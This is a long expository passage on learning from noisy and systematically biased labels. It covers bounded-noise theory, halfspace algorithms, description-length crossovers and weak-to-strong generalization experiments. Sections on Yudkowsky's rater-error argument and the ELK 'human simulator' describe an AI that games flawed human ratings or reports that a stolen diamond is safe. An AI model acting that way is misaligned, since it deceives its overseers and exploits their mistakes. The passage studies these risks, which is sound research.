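Im and Grigas also conclude that ignoring the noise is optimal up to a constant factor, but their bounds are much coarser. Their guarantee depends on ρ, the upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates at any input. It allows error of up to 3ρ beyond the usual sampling error, so it is uninformative once ρ reaches one third. In the example with easy and hard inputs, ρ is 0.9, yet a student with a suitable class can eventually recover the true rule. Im and Grigas acknowledge that the lasting error can vanish when the flip rate doesn't depend on the true label. Relative signal strength explains why, since the amount of noise matters less than whether it changes which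 answer is more common.

Zhu and colleagues tested the policy on CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. They ran the photographs through DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, then fitted a simple linear classifier to its output using the uncorrected human labels. The classifier was 95.7% accurate on test images. A large network trained from scratch on noisy labels did much worse as the noise increased, since it could fit the errors too.

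They estimate that the human annotators were more likely to choose a particular wrong label than the correct one on at most about 4% of the images. If that is right, the annotators made many mistakes but rarely preferred a wrong category consistently. However, the estimate is a conjecture, and it required the correct labels because it compares a classifier trained on the human labels with one trained on the correct ones.

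### What efficient algorithms can achieve

When there are too many rules to try one by one, noise rates that vary with the input can make the right rule much harder to compute, even though the labels still contain the information needed to find it. The standard test case is the *halfspace*, a rule that labels an input "positive" if a weighted sum of its features exceeds some threshold. Known methods learn halfspaces efficiently from correct labels and from randomly flipped ones. If an adversary can choose which labels to corrupt, researchers believe that no efficient method can do even slightly better than guessing.

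Bounded noise lies between these cases, and for three decades nobody knew an efficient method that worked for every distribution of inputs. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos recall that no known efficient method could guarantee even 49% error on rules of the form "positive if the input has any of these features" with a noise rate of at most 1%.

Their algorithm closed that gap. It uses a loss that, for a candidate halfspace, equals

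$$(\text{chance of contradicting the label at }x-\lambda)\times(\text{distance of }x\text{ from the boundary})$$

averaged over the inputs, with λ set close to the noise bound η. If λ is slightly above η, the true halfspace has a negative loss, because it contradicts the label at x with probability η(x), which is less than λ. The halfspace with the lowest loss must then also have a negative loss, so it must contradict fewer than a share λ of the labels among inputs beyond some distance from its boundary. The algorithm keeps its predictions for those inputs and repeats the procedure on the rest. It ends up with a list of halfspaces that together contradict at most a share η + ε of the labels.

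With random flips, a rule that contradicts little more than a share η of the labels is close to the true rule, since the true rule itself contradicts a share η. With bounded noise, the same guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose a tenth of the inputs have a noise rate of 0.2 and the rest have none. The supervisor is then wrong only 2% of the time, so the true halfspace contradicts 2% of the labels. The algorithm guarantees only that its rule contradicts at most a little over 20% of them. By the formula for varying noise rates, a rule that contradicts 20% of these labels could have a true error of 22%, eleven times the supervisor's.

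This is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm may do better in practice. But several results suggest that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more:

- *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) considers algorithms that use the data only through averages, as gradient methods do. It proves that they can't efficiently guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even if the best halfspace contradicts almost none of the labels.
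- Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raise the limit for such algorithms to η itself. It holds even if every noise rate is either 0 or η and the overwhelming majority of labels have no noise.
- Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, cover every polynomial-time algorithm, but only up to a constant factor. They also have to assume that a well-known cryptographic problem, learning with errors, is hard.

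The cryptographic problem is to distinguish noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from random numbers. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues convert either input into labelled examples. If there is a hidden solution, the labels follow a halfspace with a little bounded noise; otherwise, they are nearly independent of the inputs. A learner that could get its error well below η in the first case would solve the cryptographic problem.

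Bounded noise is harder for algorithms than uniform random flips, even though it can only make the labels more accurate. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the older algorithms had overfitted to the assumption of uniform noise. According to *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025), uniform noise has symmetries that let errors from different regions cancel out, and bounded noise generally lacks them.

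Recent work has reduced the number of labels needed but hasn't removed the limit on accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues study halfspaces with a *margin*, where no input lies within distance γ of the true boundary. The number of labels their algorithm needs grows as 1/(γε)², up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best efficient methods for random flips. Its guaranteed error is still η + ε. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) also gives an efficient method that needs close to the minimum number of labels.

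Assumptions about the inputs can remove the limit. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) gives two algorithms for Gaussian inputs with bounded noise. The first has a manageable running time unless one of the two answers is very rare. The second is slower but allows noise rates up to exactly one half. As of November 2026, *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) reports no known efficient method that gets within ε of the best error for general halfspaces beyond Gaussian inputs, unless the student can also ask the supervisor to compare inputs.

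A student can partly check these assumptions. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* gives an efficient procedure that accepts or rejects a data set. Whenever it accepts, it returns a halfspace that contradicts at most ε more of the labels than the best halfspace does. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) addresses the same problem for halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin. But the guarantee covers only agreement with the supervisor's labels, which may be wrong. If a supervisor consistently labelled Gaussian inputs by the wrong halfspace, its labels would look noiseless, and the data should pass.

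## Errors that follow a rule the student can learn

Under bounded noise, the correct label is the more likely one at every input. That condition fails for a supervisor who makes mistakes but always gives the same input the same label. At each input, the supervisor is either always right or always wrong, so the error rate η(x) is 0 or 1, and where it is 1 the student only ever sees the wrong label.

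The shifted supervisor, which labels by the rule "positive above 70", makes errors that follow a rule the student can learn. So does any trained classifier that outputs its single best guess. Diochnos points out the danger in semi-supervised learning, where a model trained on some correct labels then labels more data itself. If the model is biased in one part of the input space, more than half of its labels there may be wrong.

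Asking again does not help. Twenty-five votes from the shifted supervisor on the input 60 are 25 copies of the same wrong answer.

Even so, a student can sometimes recover the truth from labels like these. In other cases, it copies the supervisor's errors or does worse than the supervisor.

### Three supervisors with the same accuracy

The true rule is again "positive above 50", the student again chooses among 101 thresholds, and it has so many labels that sampling error is negligible. Three supervisors are each wrong on 20% of inputs, with no randomness at all:

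- The shifted supervisor is wrong between 50 and 70. "Positive above 70" contradicts none of its labels, so the student copies it and is wrong on the same 20% of inputs.
- Another supervisor is wrong only between 4 and 24, where it calls everything positive. The true rule contradicts those 20% of labels. Lowering the threshold to 4 would match them, but it would contradict the correct labels between 24 and 50, or 26% of the total. No threshold does better than 50, so the student recovers the truth.
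- The last supervisor is wrong only between 20 and 40. "Positive above 20" contradicts only the labels between 40 and 50, which is 10% of the total, while the true rule contradicts 20%. The student picks 20 and is wrong on everything between 20 and 50. Its error is 30%, which is worse than the supervisor's.

The difference comes from how many mistakes each rule shares with the supervisor. Where both are wrong, the rule matches the label and the true rule does not. Where only the rule is wrong, the true rule matches the label instead. A rule therefore fits the labels better than the true rule exactly when the supervisor shares more than half of that rule's mistakes. "Positive above 4" is wrong on 46% of inputs, and the supervisor that errs between 4 and 24 shares its mistakes on 20% of inputs, which is less than half of the 46%. "Positive above 20" is wrong on 30% of inputs, and the supervisor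 that errs between 20 and 40 shares two thirds of those mistakes.

Sliding the block of errors along the line shows how abruptly the outcome can change:

| Inputs the supervisor mislabels | Threshold the student picks | Labels the student contradicts | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 24 | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 9 to 29 | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 11 to 31 | 11 | 19% | 39% |
| 20 to 40 | 20 | 10% | 30% |
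| 30 to 50 | 30 | 0% | 20% |

When the block moves from 9 to 11, the student's error rate rises from 0% to 39%. But its disagreement with the labels, which is the only rate it can measure, falls by one percentage point.

An error of 39% is close to the worst possible, because two rules that each contradict at most 20% of the labels can differ on at most 40% of inputs. Diochnos shows that an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt can get close to this limit in another class, where a rule's answer depends only on how many bits of the input are ones. (If the class were convex, meaning that it contained the average of any two of its rules, there would be a guarantee against doing worse than the supervisor in squared error. The thresholds are not a convex class.)

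A student that can represent the truth but not its supervisor's mistakes can still do worse than the supervisor. No threshold can reproduce a separate block of errors, so the student can't copy the mistakes of either the supervisor that errs between 4 and 24 or the one that errs between 20 and 40. Yet it recovers the truth from one and does worse than the other supervisor. Similarly, a reader who can absorb only grammatical sentences won't necessarily recover the truth from a misprint. If a textbook has the misprint "the drug is noq safe", the reader has to replace it with something grammatical, and "now safe" is as close as "not safe".

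The student can recover the truth only if the true rule contradicts fewer labels than any other rule in the student's class. This condition fails if the class also contains the supervisor's own rule, which contradicts no labels.

### Noise is relative to the student

Another supervisor might mislabel every input whose third decimal digit is 0 or 1. Its errors follow a fixed rule that is easy to learn, and they affect a fifth of inputs. Any two of the student's thresholds differ on a stretch at least one unit long, and the supervisor is wrong on exactly 20% of that stretch. The supervisor therefore shares a fifth of every threshold's mistakes, as the flipping supervisor does on average, so the ranking formula still holds. The formula works for non-random errors as long as they are equally common in every region where one of the student's rules differs from the truth.

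A student that could represent rules about the third decimal could learn this supervisor's pattern and copy it. So whether an error is noise depends on the student as well as the supervisor. An error is noise to a student that cannot predict it from anything the student represents. Burns and colleagues make the same distinction, and expect a student with enough data to generalize well when it cannot predict the supervisor's errors at all.

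The third-decimal pattern looks like noise only to students that can learn a limited class of functions, but some short, fixed rules look like noise to any learner that could run in practice. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and a tiny change to the input produces a string that looks unrelated. A supervisor could combine each input with a secret 128-bit key, hash the result, read the output as a number, and give the wrong label whenever that number falls in the lowest fifth of the possible range.

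This supervisor always gives the same input the same label, so η(x) is 0 or 1 for every x. A short program and the key are enough to compute every mistake. But to predict them, a student would have to find the key among about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities or discover a weakness in the hash that cryptographers have missed. If the hash is as secure as cryptographers believe, no feasible learner can distinguish these errors from coin flips, and a student choosing among thresholds can recover the truth as before.

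Without the secret key, a student that happened to try the right hash function could confirm its guess with a few dozen labels and predict every error from then on.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes this idea. It describes data using a program with limited running time, plus the bits the program fails to predict. In the shortest such description, the program's length measures the structure in the data, called *epiplexity*, and the number of leftover bits measures the randomness. By these measures, uniformly random data has a lot of randomness and almost no structure.

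Errors from a keyed hash should look random if the key is unknown and could be anything. But for any particular key, there is a short, fast program that has the key built in. The definition limits how long a program may run, but not how long it takes to find, and a student has to find the program as well as run it.

A student with unlimited computing power would do worse with this supervisor than an ordinary student would. If it searched all programs for the shortest one that produces the supervisor's labels, it would eventually find the key, reproduce every label including the wrong ones, and be wrong on a fifth of new inputs. An ordinary student would miss the pattern in the errors and get nearly everything right.

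### When an error rule pays for itself

A student that is a large neural network can represent almost any pattern of errors, so it matters more whether the pattern is worth learning. Description length is a rough way to judge this.

If a student describes m labels by giving the true rule and a list of exceptions, the list costs about 0.72 bits per label at η = 0.2, as it did for random flips. Alternatively, the student can give the true rule and a second rule that predicts the supervisor's errors. The second rule has a fixed cost, however many labels there are. If it takes 200 bits, it becomes the cheaper option when

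$$0.722\,m>200,\quad\text{or}\quad m>277$$

After about 277 labels, a student that prefers the shortest total description will switch to an explanation that reproduces the supervisor's mistakes. This never happens when labels are flipped at random, because no fixed rule predicts the flips, and more labels bring more flips to describe.

The crossover comes later if the error rule is longer or errors are rarer:

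| Length of the error rule | Labels needed at η = 0.2 | At η = 0.05 | At η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 277 | 698 | 2,475 |
| 10,000 bits | 13,900 | 34,900 | 124,000 |
| 1 million bits | 1.4 million | 3.5 million | 12.4 million |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 1% through more careful labelling delays the crossover only by a factor of nine.

A stronger preference for simple rules also delays the crossover. Zhu and Srebro's student multiplies the length of its rule by a factor λ, which moves the crossover from 277 labels to 277λ. If λ is the square root of the number of labels, the crossover comes at about 77,000 labels. Excluding a rule from the student's class has the same effect as giving that rule infinite length. The threshold student can never learn "positive between 4 and 24, and above 50", however many labels it sees, because its class doesn't contain that rule. A student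 that could add switches at whole numbers would need about 13 bits to describe the two extra ones, and about 20 labels would be enough to justify the added length.

An error rule can be useful even if it is imperfect. If a supervisor is wrong 80% of the time on a certain quarter of inputs and always right elsewhere, a rule that identifies the quarter reduces the bits needed to record exceptions from 0.72 to 0.18 per label. If the rule takes 200 bits to describe, including it shortens the total description after about 370 labels. A student can therefore learn the broad outline of its supervisor's errors long before it learns the details.

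Neural networks do not literally minimize description length, so these numbers are only a guide. But networks often learn broad patterns before individual exceptions, and an error that recurs on many similar inputs is a broad pattern. Stopping training early may therefore keep a network from learning random flips, but it protects less against recurring errors.

### Errors in human ratings

In item 20 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI alignment to fail, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument about the people who rate an AI's outputs. He describes their mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of human answers would then also predict the errors, including the high scores that people give to outputs that fool them. A student that learned human feedback perfectly would therefore learn an inaccurate description of what people want.

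If the errors follow a consistent rule, a student trained on 100,000 ratings, a fifth of them wrong, would find it worth learning a rule of up to 72,000 bits, or about 1,500 words of plain text. Many biases can be described in far fewer words, such as "prefers the more confident answer".

Raters also make random mistakes, such as misreading an input or pressing the wrong button, and a student treats these differently from systematic errors. Suppose raters always mislabel the same 5% of inputs and mislabel another 15% by chance. A student flexible enough to learn the systematic errors would average out the random ones and be wrong on 5% of inputs. It would be 95% accurate where its raters were 80% accurate, for a performance gap recovered of 0.75, but it would still have all of their systematic errors. A student outperforming its supervisors is therefore not good evidence against item 20.

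A 5% error rate is an average over inputs like those in the training data. Simplicia, the optimist in Davis's dialogue, might see it as the small performance reduction she expected, but Yudkowsky's conclusion is about a system that maximizes the ratings. Suppose 1% of possible answers are bad but raters score them above every good answer. An answer chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of these, but a system that generates 1,000 answers and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating will almost certainly choose one.

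This is a real gap in the analogy between biased ratings and noisy digit labels, but it does not establish Yudkowsky's view that the result would be fatal. Whether it would be depends on what the system can do and how bad the highest-rated outputs are, neither of which the theory of label noise covers.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example in which the student might learn the supervisor's beliefs instead of the truth. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on answers from people who have watched the video.

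The developers want a *direct translator*, a reporter that puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

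The two reporters give the same answers except where people are wrong, and there only the simulator matches the labels. Christiano and colleagues conclude that any human mistake in the training data favours the simulator, and that training a translator in some sense requires data with no systematic errors.

That is true if fitting the labels is all that matters, but a preference for shorter rules can still favour the translator when some labels are wrong. If the translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator and there are 10,000 labels, listing the human mistakes as exceptions takes less than 1,000 bits as long as there are fewer than about 130 of them, an error rate of just over 1%. Christiano and colleagues argue, without the calculation, that a training method that favoured the translator on perfect data would still favour it on slightly imperfect data.

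They also suggest ways to keep mistakes within that margin. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. They could train another AI to point out how the person might be mistaken. They could find the few labels that most influence the reporter, then recheck or discard them.

All of this helps only if the translator is shorter than the simulator, which is far from certain. The translator might be shorter because it only has to locate certain human concepts in the predictor, while the simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. But the translator gets longer the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours, whereas the simulator's length depends only on the complexity of human reasoning. If the predictor represented the vault as a vast collection of atoms, a definition of "diamond" in its terms could be extremely long.

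The simulator might also be much shorter than it appears. A capable predictor probably needs a model of people anyway, and the reporter could reuse it. Simulating a person would then add little more to the reporter's length than a pointer to the right part of the predictor.

There may also be ways to distinguish the two that don't use length. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals that look for signs of a human model inside the reporter. For example, developers could train an auxiliary model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and favour reporters whose activity doesn't allow good predictions. Such a method relies on information that is not in the labels, about which computations resemble the supervisor's own reasoning.

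### When the truth is the easier rule

The best reply to this argument is that real students may find the truth easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. This fits Burns and colleagues' explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, in which the task is already *salient* to the strong model, or prominently represented in it. A model trained on a lot of text may well have learned to represent clearly whether a film review is favourable. But a small language model's mistakes may come from accidents of its training, and describing them exactly could take almost as many bits as describing the model itself. If the description took a million bits, then at η = 0.2 the student would need 1.4 million labels to justify learning the mistakes.

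This would explain why students large enough to imitate their supervisors can still outperform them. Burns and colleagues trained their students on limited data, with only a few passes through it.

Experiments with linear probes also give some direct evidence about salience. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on correct labels had an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 82% for models fully trained on correct labels. When the researchers first trained the strong model on weak labels and then fitted a probe using correct labels, accuracy was 78%. So training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, although the researchers still needed correct labels to find them.

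Salience can also be increased without labels. Before training the student to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring the preferences. This improved the share of the gap recovered by about 10–20%.

The reply is less reassuring when the supervisors are people. The length of an error rule depends on the concepts that the student already has, and human misconceptions appear often in the writing that models are trained on. If the student represents a million features, selecting one of them takes about 20 bits. "What is correct" might be one of these features, and "what a hurried rater would say" might be another. Both rules would then take about 20 bits to specify, so the true rule would be no simpler, and even a few systematic errors in the labels would favour the rule that predicts the rater's opinion.

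Whether the truth is the easier rule is therefore an empirical question about each student and supervisor.

### What simplicity cannot separate

Even a clever student that learns everything about its supervisor, mistakes included, cannot use the labels alone to separate the mistakes from the truth. The description with a 200-bit error rule contains the true rule, but the labels would be the same if the combined rule were the truth and the supervisor never made a mistake.

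*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a version of this for people's goals. The student is an AI that tries to infer what a person wants from how they act. It already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so more observation cannot help. It has to divide that behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner*, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors.

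Much earlier work assumed that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often than worse ones. Like the assumption that label errors are random, this fails when the errors are systematic. If someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, an AI that learns from their choices under this assumption will infer that they wanted the result.

Without some assumption about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work, because three absurd pairs are always among the simplest:

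- The person has no goals, and the planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person's goal in every situation is to do exactly what they do, and they are perfectly rational.
- The person's goal in every situation is to avoid doing what they do, and they are perfectly irrational.

Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. Each of these pairs contains that information and only a few extra instructions, so no other pair can be much shorter.

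They also prove that reversing a person's goals barely changes the length of an explanation. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, so does the opposite reward function paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. The two pairs differ by only a couple of minus signs. For the same reason, we can't use simplicity to choose between a threshold rule with a supervisor who is usually right and the opposite rule with a supervisor who is usually wrong.

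The theorem holds only for description languages in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short, because simplicity depends on the language used. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are usually longer than the absurd ones. Their reason is that an account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

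One could also object that the absurd pairs are short only because they can hide a better explanation. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself combine goals with biases. An AI could then look inside the program, instead of comparing the lengths of different pairs, and might find a useful division into parts. It would still need a reason to treat one part as the goals and another as the errors, and to rule out the reversed version.

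Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons *normative assumptions*, and they hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some normative assumptions. But relying on that agreement alone would be risky, because people who share a rater's bias may not recognize it as an error.

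## Experiments that vary the pattern of label errors

A student recovers the truth from the flipping supervisor but copies the mistakes of the shifted supervisor, even though both are 80% accurate. Several experiments make a similar comparison with real networks. Some change which labels are wrong while keeping the share of wrong labels fixed, and one changes only how easily the student can predict the mistakes.

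### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Simplicia's evidence that networks tolerate noise comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). They started with correctly labelled images and added images with random labels, up to 100 for each correct one. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with random ones, so it was hard to tell whether the damage came from the noise or from the loss of correct labels. This study kept the number of correct labels fixed as the noise grew.

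With 20 random labels for each clean one, the right digit gets about 3 of every 21 labels, one from the clean label and about two from random labels that are right by chance, since there are ten digits. Each of the nine wrong digits gets about 2. Wrong labels outnumber right ones six to one, but the right digit is still about 1.5 times as common as any other. With 100 random labels for each clean one, the right digit gets about 11 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10.

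| Images | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels that are right | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 18% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 17% | 70% |

(The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's top five guesses.) Larger networks generally tolerated label errors better. On the digits at 100 to 1, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, was only 40% accurate.

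The networks needed more data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels, including the random ones, rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a factor of 23. This is close to the theoretical factor of (51/11)², or about 21. The number of labels needed to detect the right digit's lead over each wrong one grows with the inverse square of that lead, which fell from 1/11 of all labels to 1/51.

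The design could have made the task too easy, because the same image usually appeared many times, once with its clean label and otherwise with random ones, and a network could in principle have taken a majority vote over each image's labels. Rolnick and colleagues checked this with 2,500 clean digits, putting the random labels either on those same images or on new ones. The results were essentially identical, so the networks must have been combining labels across different images.

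They also propose an explanation for this. A network usually adjusts its weights after each batch of examples, 128 at a time in most of these experiments. Within a batch, the random labels push the weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels push them the same way. Larger batches cancel more of the noise. To simulate an infinitely large batch, the researchers replaced the random labels with a term in the loss that had the same average effect. The network's accuracy then did not fall at all as they increased the noise.

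In that limit, random labels only make the network less confident. At 20 to 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right digit a probability of 14% and every other digit 9.5%. The right digit still has the highest probability, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on which answer it ranks first.

### Noise with a favourite wrong answer

Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly over the wrong answers. Someone labelling digits is more likely to call a 4 a 9 than a 0. In a second experiment, Rolnick and colleagues therefore kept 20 noisy labels for each clean one but biased the noisy labels towards particular wrong digits. A parameter, δ, controlled the bias. At δ = 0 the noise was uniform, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong digit appeared as often as the right one.

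They tried favouring the digits that a network most often confuses with the right one, the digits it confuses least often, and digits in a random order. In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ approached 1, then dropped sharply. One forum commenter read the graph as showing a fall from nearly 90% to about 50%, the score a student would get if it had to guess between two equally common labels.

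The experiment stops at the point where the most common wrong digit is as frequent a label as the right one. If the wrong digit became clearly more common, a network that learned the labels well would answer with it nearly every time. The same thing happens with two classes when more than half the labels are wrong.

The collapse also shows why cancellation does not protect against all bad labels. Uniform noise cancels because its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, but biased noise keeps pushing the network towards the most common wrong digit. The network gets the right answer only while the push from the correct labels is stronger.

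Even with the biased noise, the probability of each wrong label depended on the true digit but not on the image, so a 7 with a bar through it was as likely to be mislabeled as one without. A supervisor who labels plain 7s correctly but always mislabels barred 7s would have a low error rate on 7s overall, and a network could easily learn the exception. Rolnick and colleagues did not test errors of this kind, and they state that their results concern noise not chosen by an adversary.

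### Mistakes by people and search engines

Images collected from the web may also belong to none of the classes. A search for "ladybug" might return a picture of a toy or a car. Rolnick and colleagues imitated this by adding images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different categories, and giving them random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell only about half as much as when the mislabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding images of pure static did not reduce accuracy.

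This makes sense if a wrong label mainly affects the network's answers on similar inputs. A random label on static teaches the network something about static, which never appears in the test. The researchers expect naturally noisy data to fall between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 cases, with some images mislabelled and others irrelevant.

Google's *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (2020) describes data sets that let researchers study real web errors at a chosen rate. The team searched the web for images by class name, and three to five people checked whether each of the nearly 213,000 images matched its class. The team then replaced part of two clean collections, one of everyday objects and one of cars, with images that had failed the check. The ten resulting data sets have error rates from 0% to 80%. Without such a design, a researcher who compares real errors with random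 flips may also be comparing different error rates.

Human labels for CIFAR-10 are more like the labels a supervisor would give. Zhu and colleagues estimated that people mislabel many of the photographs but rarely favour a particular wrong answer over the right one.

That is encouraging for photographs of cats and lorries, which people recognize easily when they pay attention, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that labellers find hard.

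### The same accuracy with and without a pattern

Burns and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the pattern of errors matters, in an appendix to their work on weak-to-strong generalization. They recorded the internal activity of a mid-sized language model as it processed a set of science questions. This gave a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. The students and supervisors were all linear probes trained on these features.

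A supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly, by giving the extra features no weight. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labelled examples and had them label another 13,000 for the student. They then compared three kinds of labels:

- With the supervisor's own labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the mistakes.
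- With correct labels flipped at random until they were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels.
- With labels from a supervisor that used 300 features, plus random flips, the student got back to about the accuracy of that supervisor before the flips.

The third result is the most informative because the labels contained both random and systematic errors, and the student removed the random ones but kept the systematic ones. This experiment uses real data to test the earlier example of raters who always mislabel 5% of inputs and mislabel others by chance.

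The student had the extra features needed for a more accurate rule, and a probe trained on correct labels could use them. But the supervisor's rule fitted the labels better, and 13,000 examples were enough for the student to find something close to it. The student still agreed with the supervisor less than 100% of the time, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

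### Six ways to be wrong equally often

Linear probes are much simpler than the language models that people actually want to supervise. Burns and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with full training of large models on several language tasks. Each set of labels had the same error rate as a real weak model's labels, but the errors fell in different places:

1. where the weak model itself made them
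2. on random examples
3. on the examples with the longest prompts
4. on the examples with the shortest prompts
5. on the examples where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
6. on the examples where that strong model was right and most confident

The students recovered very different shares of the performance gap under these patterns, although the labels were equally accurate. With a real weak model's labels, the student often improved for a while and then began to learn the weak model's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, it learned them much faster. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

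Prompt length is about as simple as an error rule can get, because the student only has to find a cut-off and reverse its answer for longer prompts. Choosing among a thousand possible cut-offs would take only 10 bits, and by the earlier description-length calculation, the rule would save that many bits after 14 labels at an error rate of 20%. No one has found a similarly short description of a small language model's errors, so it is unsurprising that the student takes longer to learn them.

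Other patterns place the errors according to the strong model's confidence. An error on an example where the model is confident contradicts much more of what it has learned than an error where its confidence is low. But errors where confidence is high may also be easier to describe, because the student already represents the difference between clear cases and doubtful ones. Neither the error rate nor the student's size determines which effect is stronger.

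Burns and colleagues point out that researchers can easily get good results by choosing the error pattern, most obviously random noise. They consider random noise a poor guide to supervising very capable models, because human errors will have their own structure.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

The six patterns change which examples have wrong labels. Another experiment by Burns and colleagues keeps the labels fixed and changes only how easily the student can predict them. They added a sentence to each prompt that gives the supervisor's judgment of whether the answer is correct and asks for the student's judgment.

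The student could now fit most of its labels by working out whether the answer was correct, or all of them by repeating the supervisor's opinion.

| Training method | Gap recovered, original prompts | Gap recovered, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Ordinary training recovered essentially nothing. The confidence term, which rewards the student for making confident predictions of its own, still helped on a few tasks, but its average was 0.046 ± 0.108.

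This is good evidence that whether an error is noise depends on the student as well as the supervisor. The supervisor, the labels and the strong model's prior knowledge were the same in both columns. The extra sentence presumably didn't make the strong model any less able to understand the questions, but the model stopped showing that ability because training on the labels rewarded something easier.

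The experiment is also an extreme case, because no developer would print the rater's verdict on every question, and a model that had to infer the verdict from what it knows about people would make some mistakes. The result therefore limits how bad things can get, but it doesn't show how close a model trained on human ratings would come to that limit. Burns and colleagues designed the experiment to test their concern that copying the supervisor was unusually difficult in their main experiments. They also propose having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model to see whether the results look similar.

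### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did on language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot comparisons. On the language tasks, agreement fell especially sharply where the supervisor was wrong. One might have expected larger students to copy more mistakes, since they may be better at predicting their supervisors.

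This result counts against a simple version of the worry about systematic errors, that a student with more capacity always fits them better. The larger students had enough capacity to fit the errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. They cite related findings from *knowledge distillation*, in which engineers train one model to imitate another and often get a surprisingly inexact copy.

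However, the students did copy some errors. With ordinary training, their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor 60% of the time, so any agreement above that must include shared mistakes. In a few cases, the confidence term lowered agreement so far that the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it had learned from.

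Whether the trend would continue with human supervisors depends on why it occurs. A larger model understands the task better, which makes the truth easier to learn, but it may be no better at predicting a small model's errors. With human supervisors, both abilities could improve together, because a larger model trained on human writing will be better at answering science questions and also at predicting which ones people get wrong.

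### Remedies for random noise

Burns and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for bad labels, and many of them did little. This is further evidence that the weak models' errors were not like random flips.

When label errors are random flips, researchers can use held-out noisy labels to decide when to stop training a student. This method is unreliable when a weak model produces the labels, because the held-out labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. A student that has begun to copy those mistakes will match the held-out labels better.

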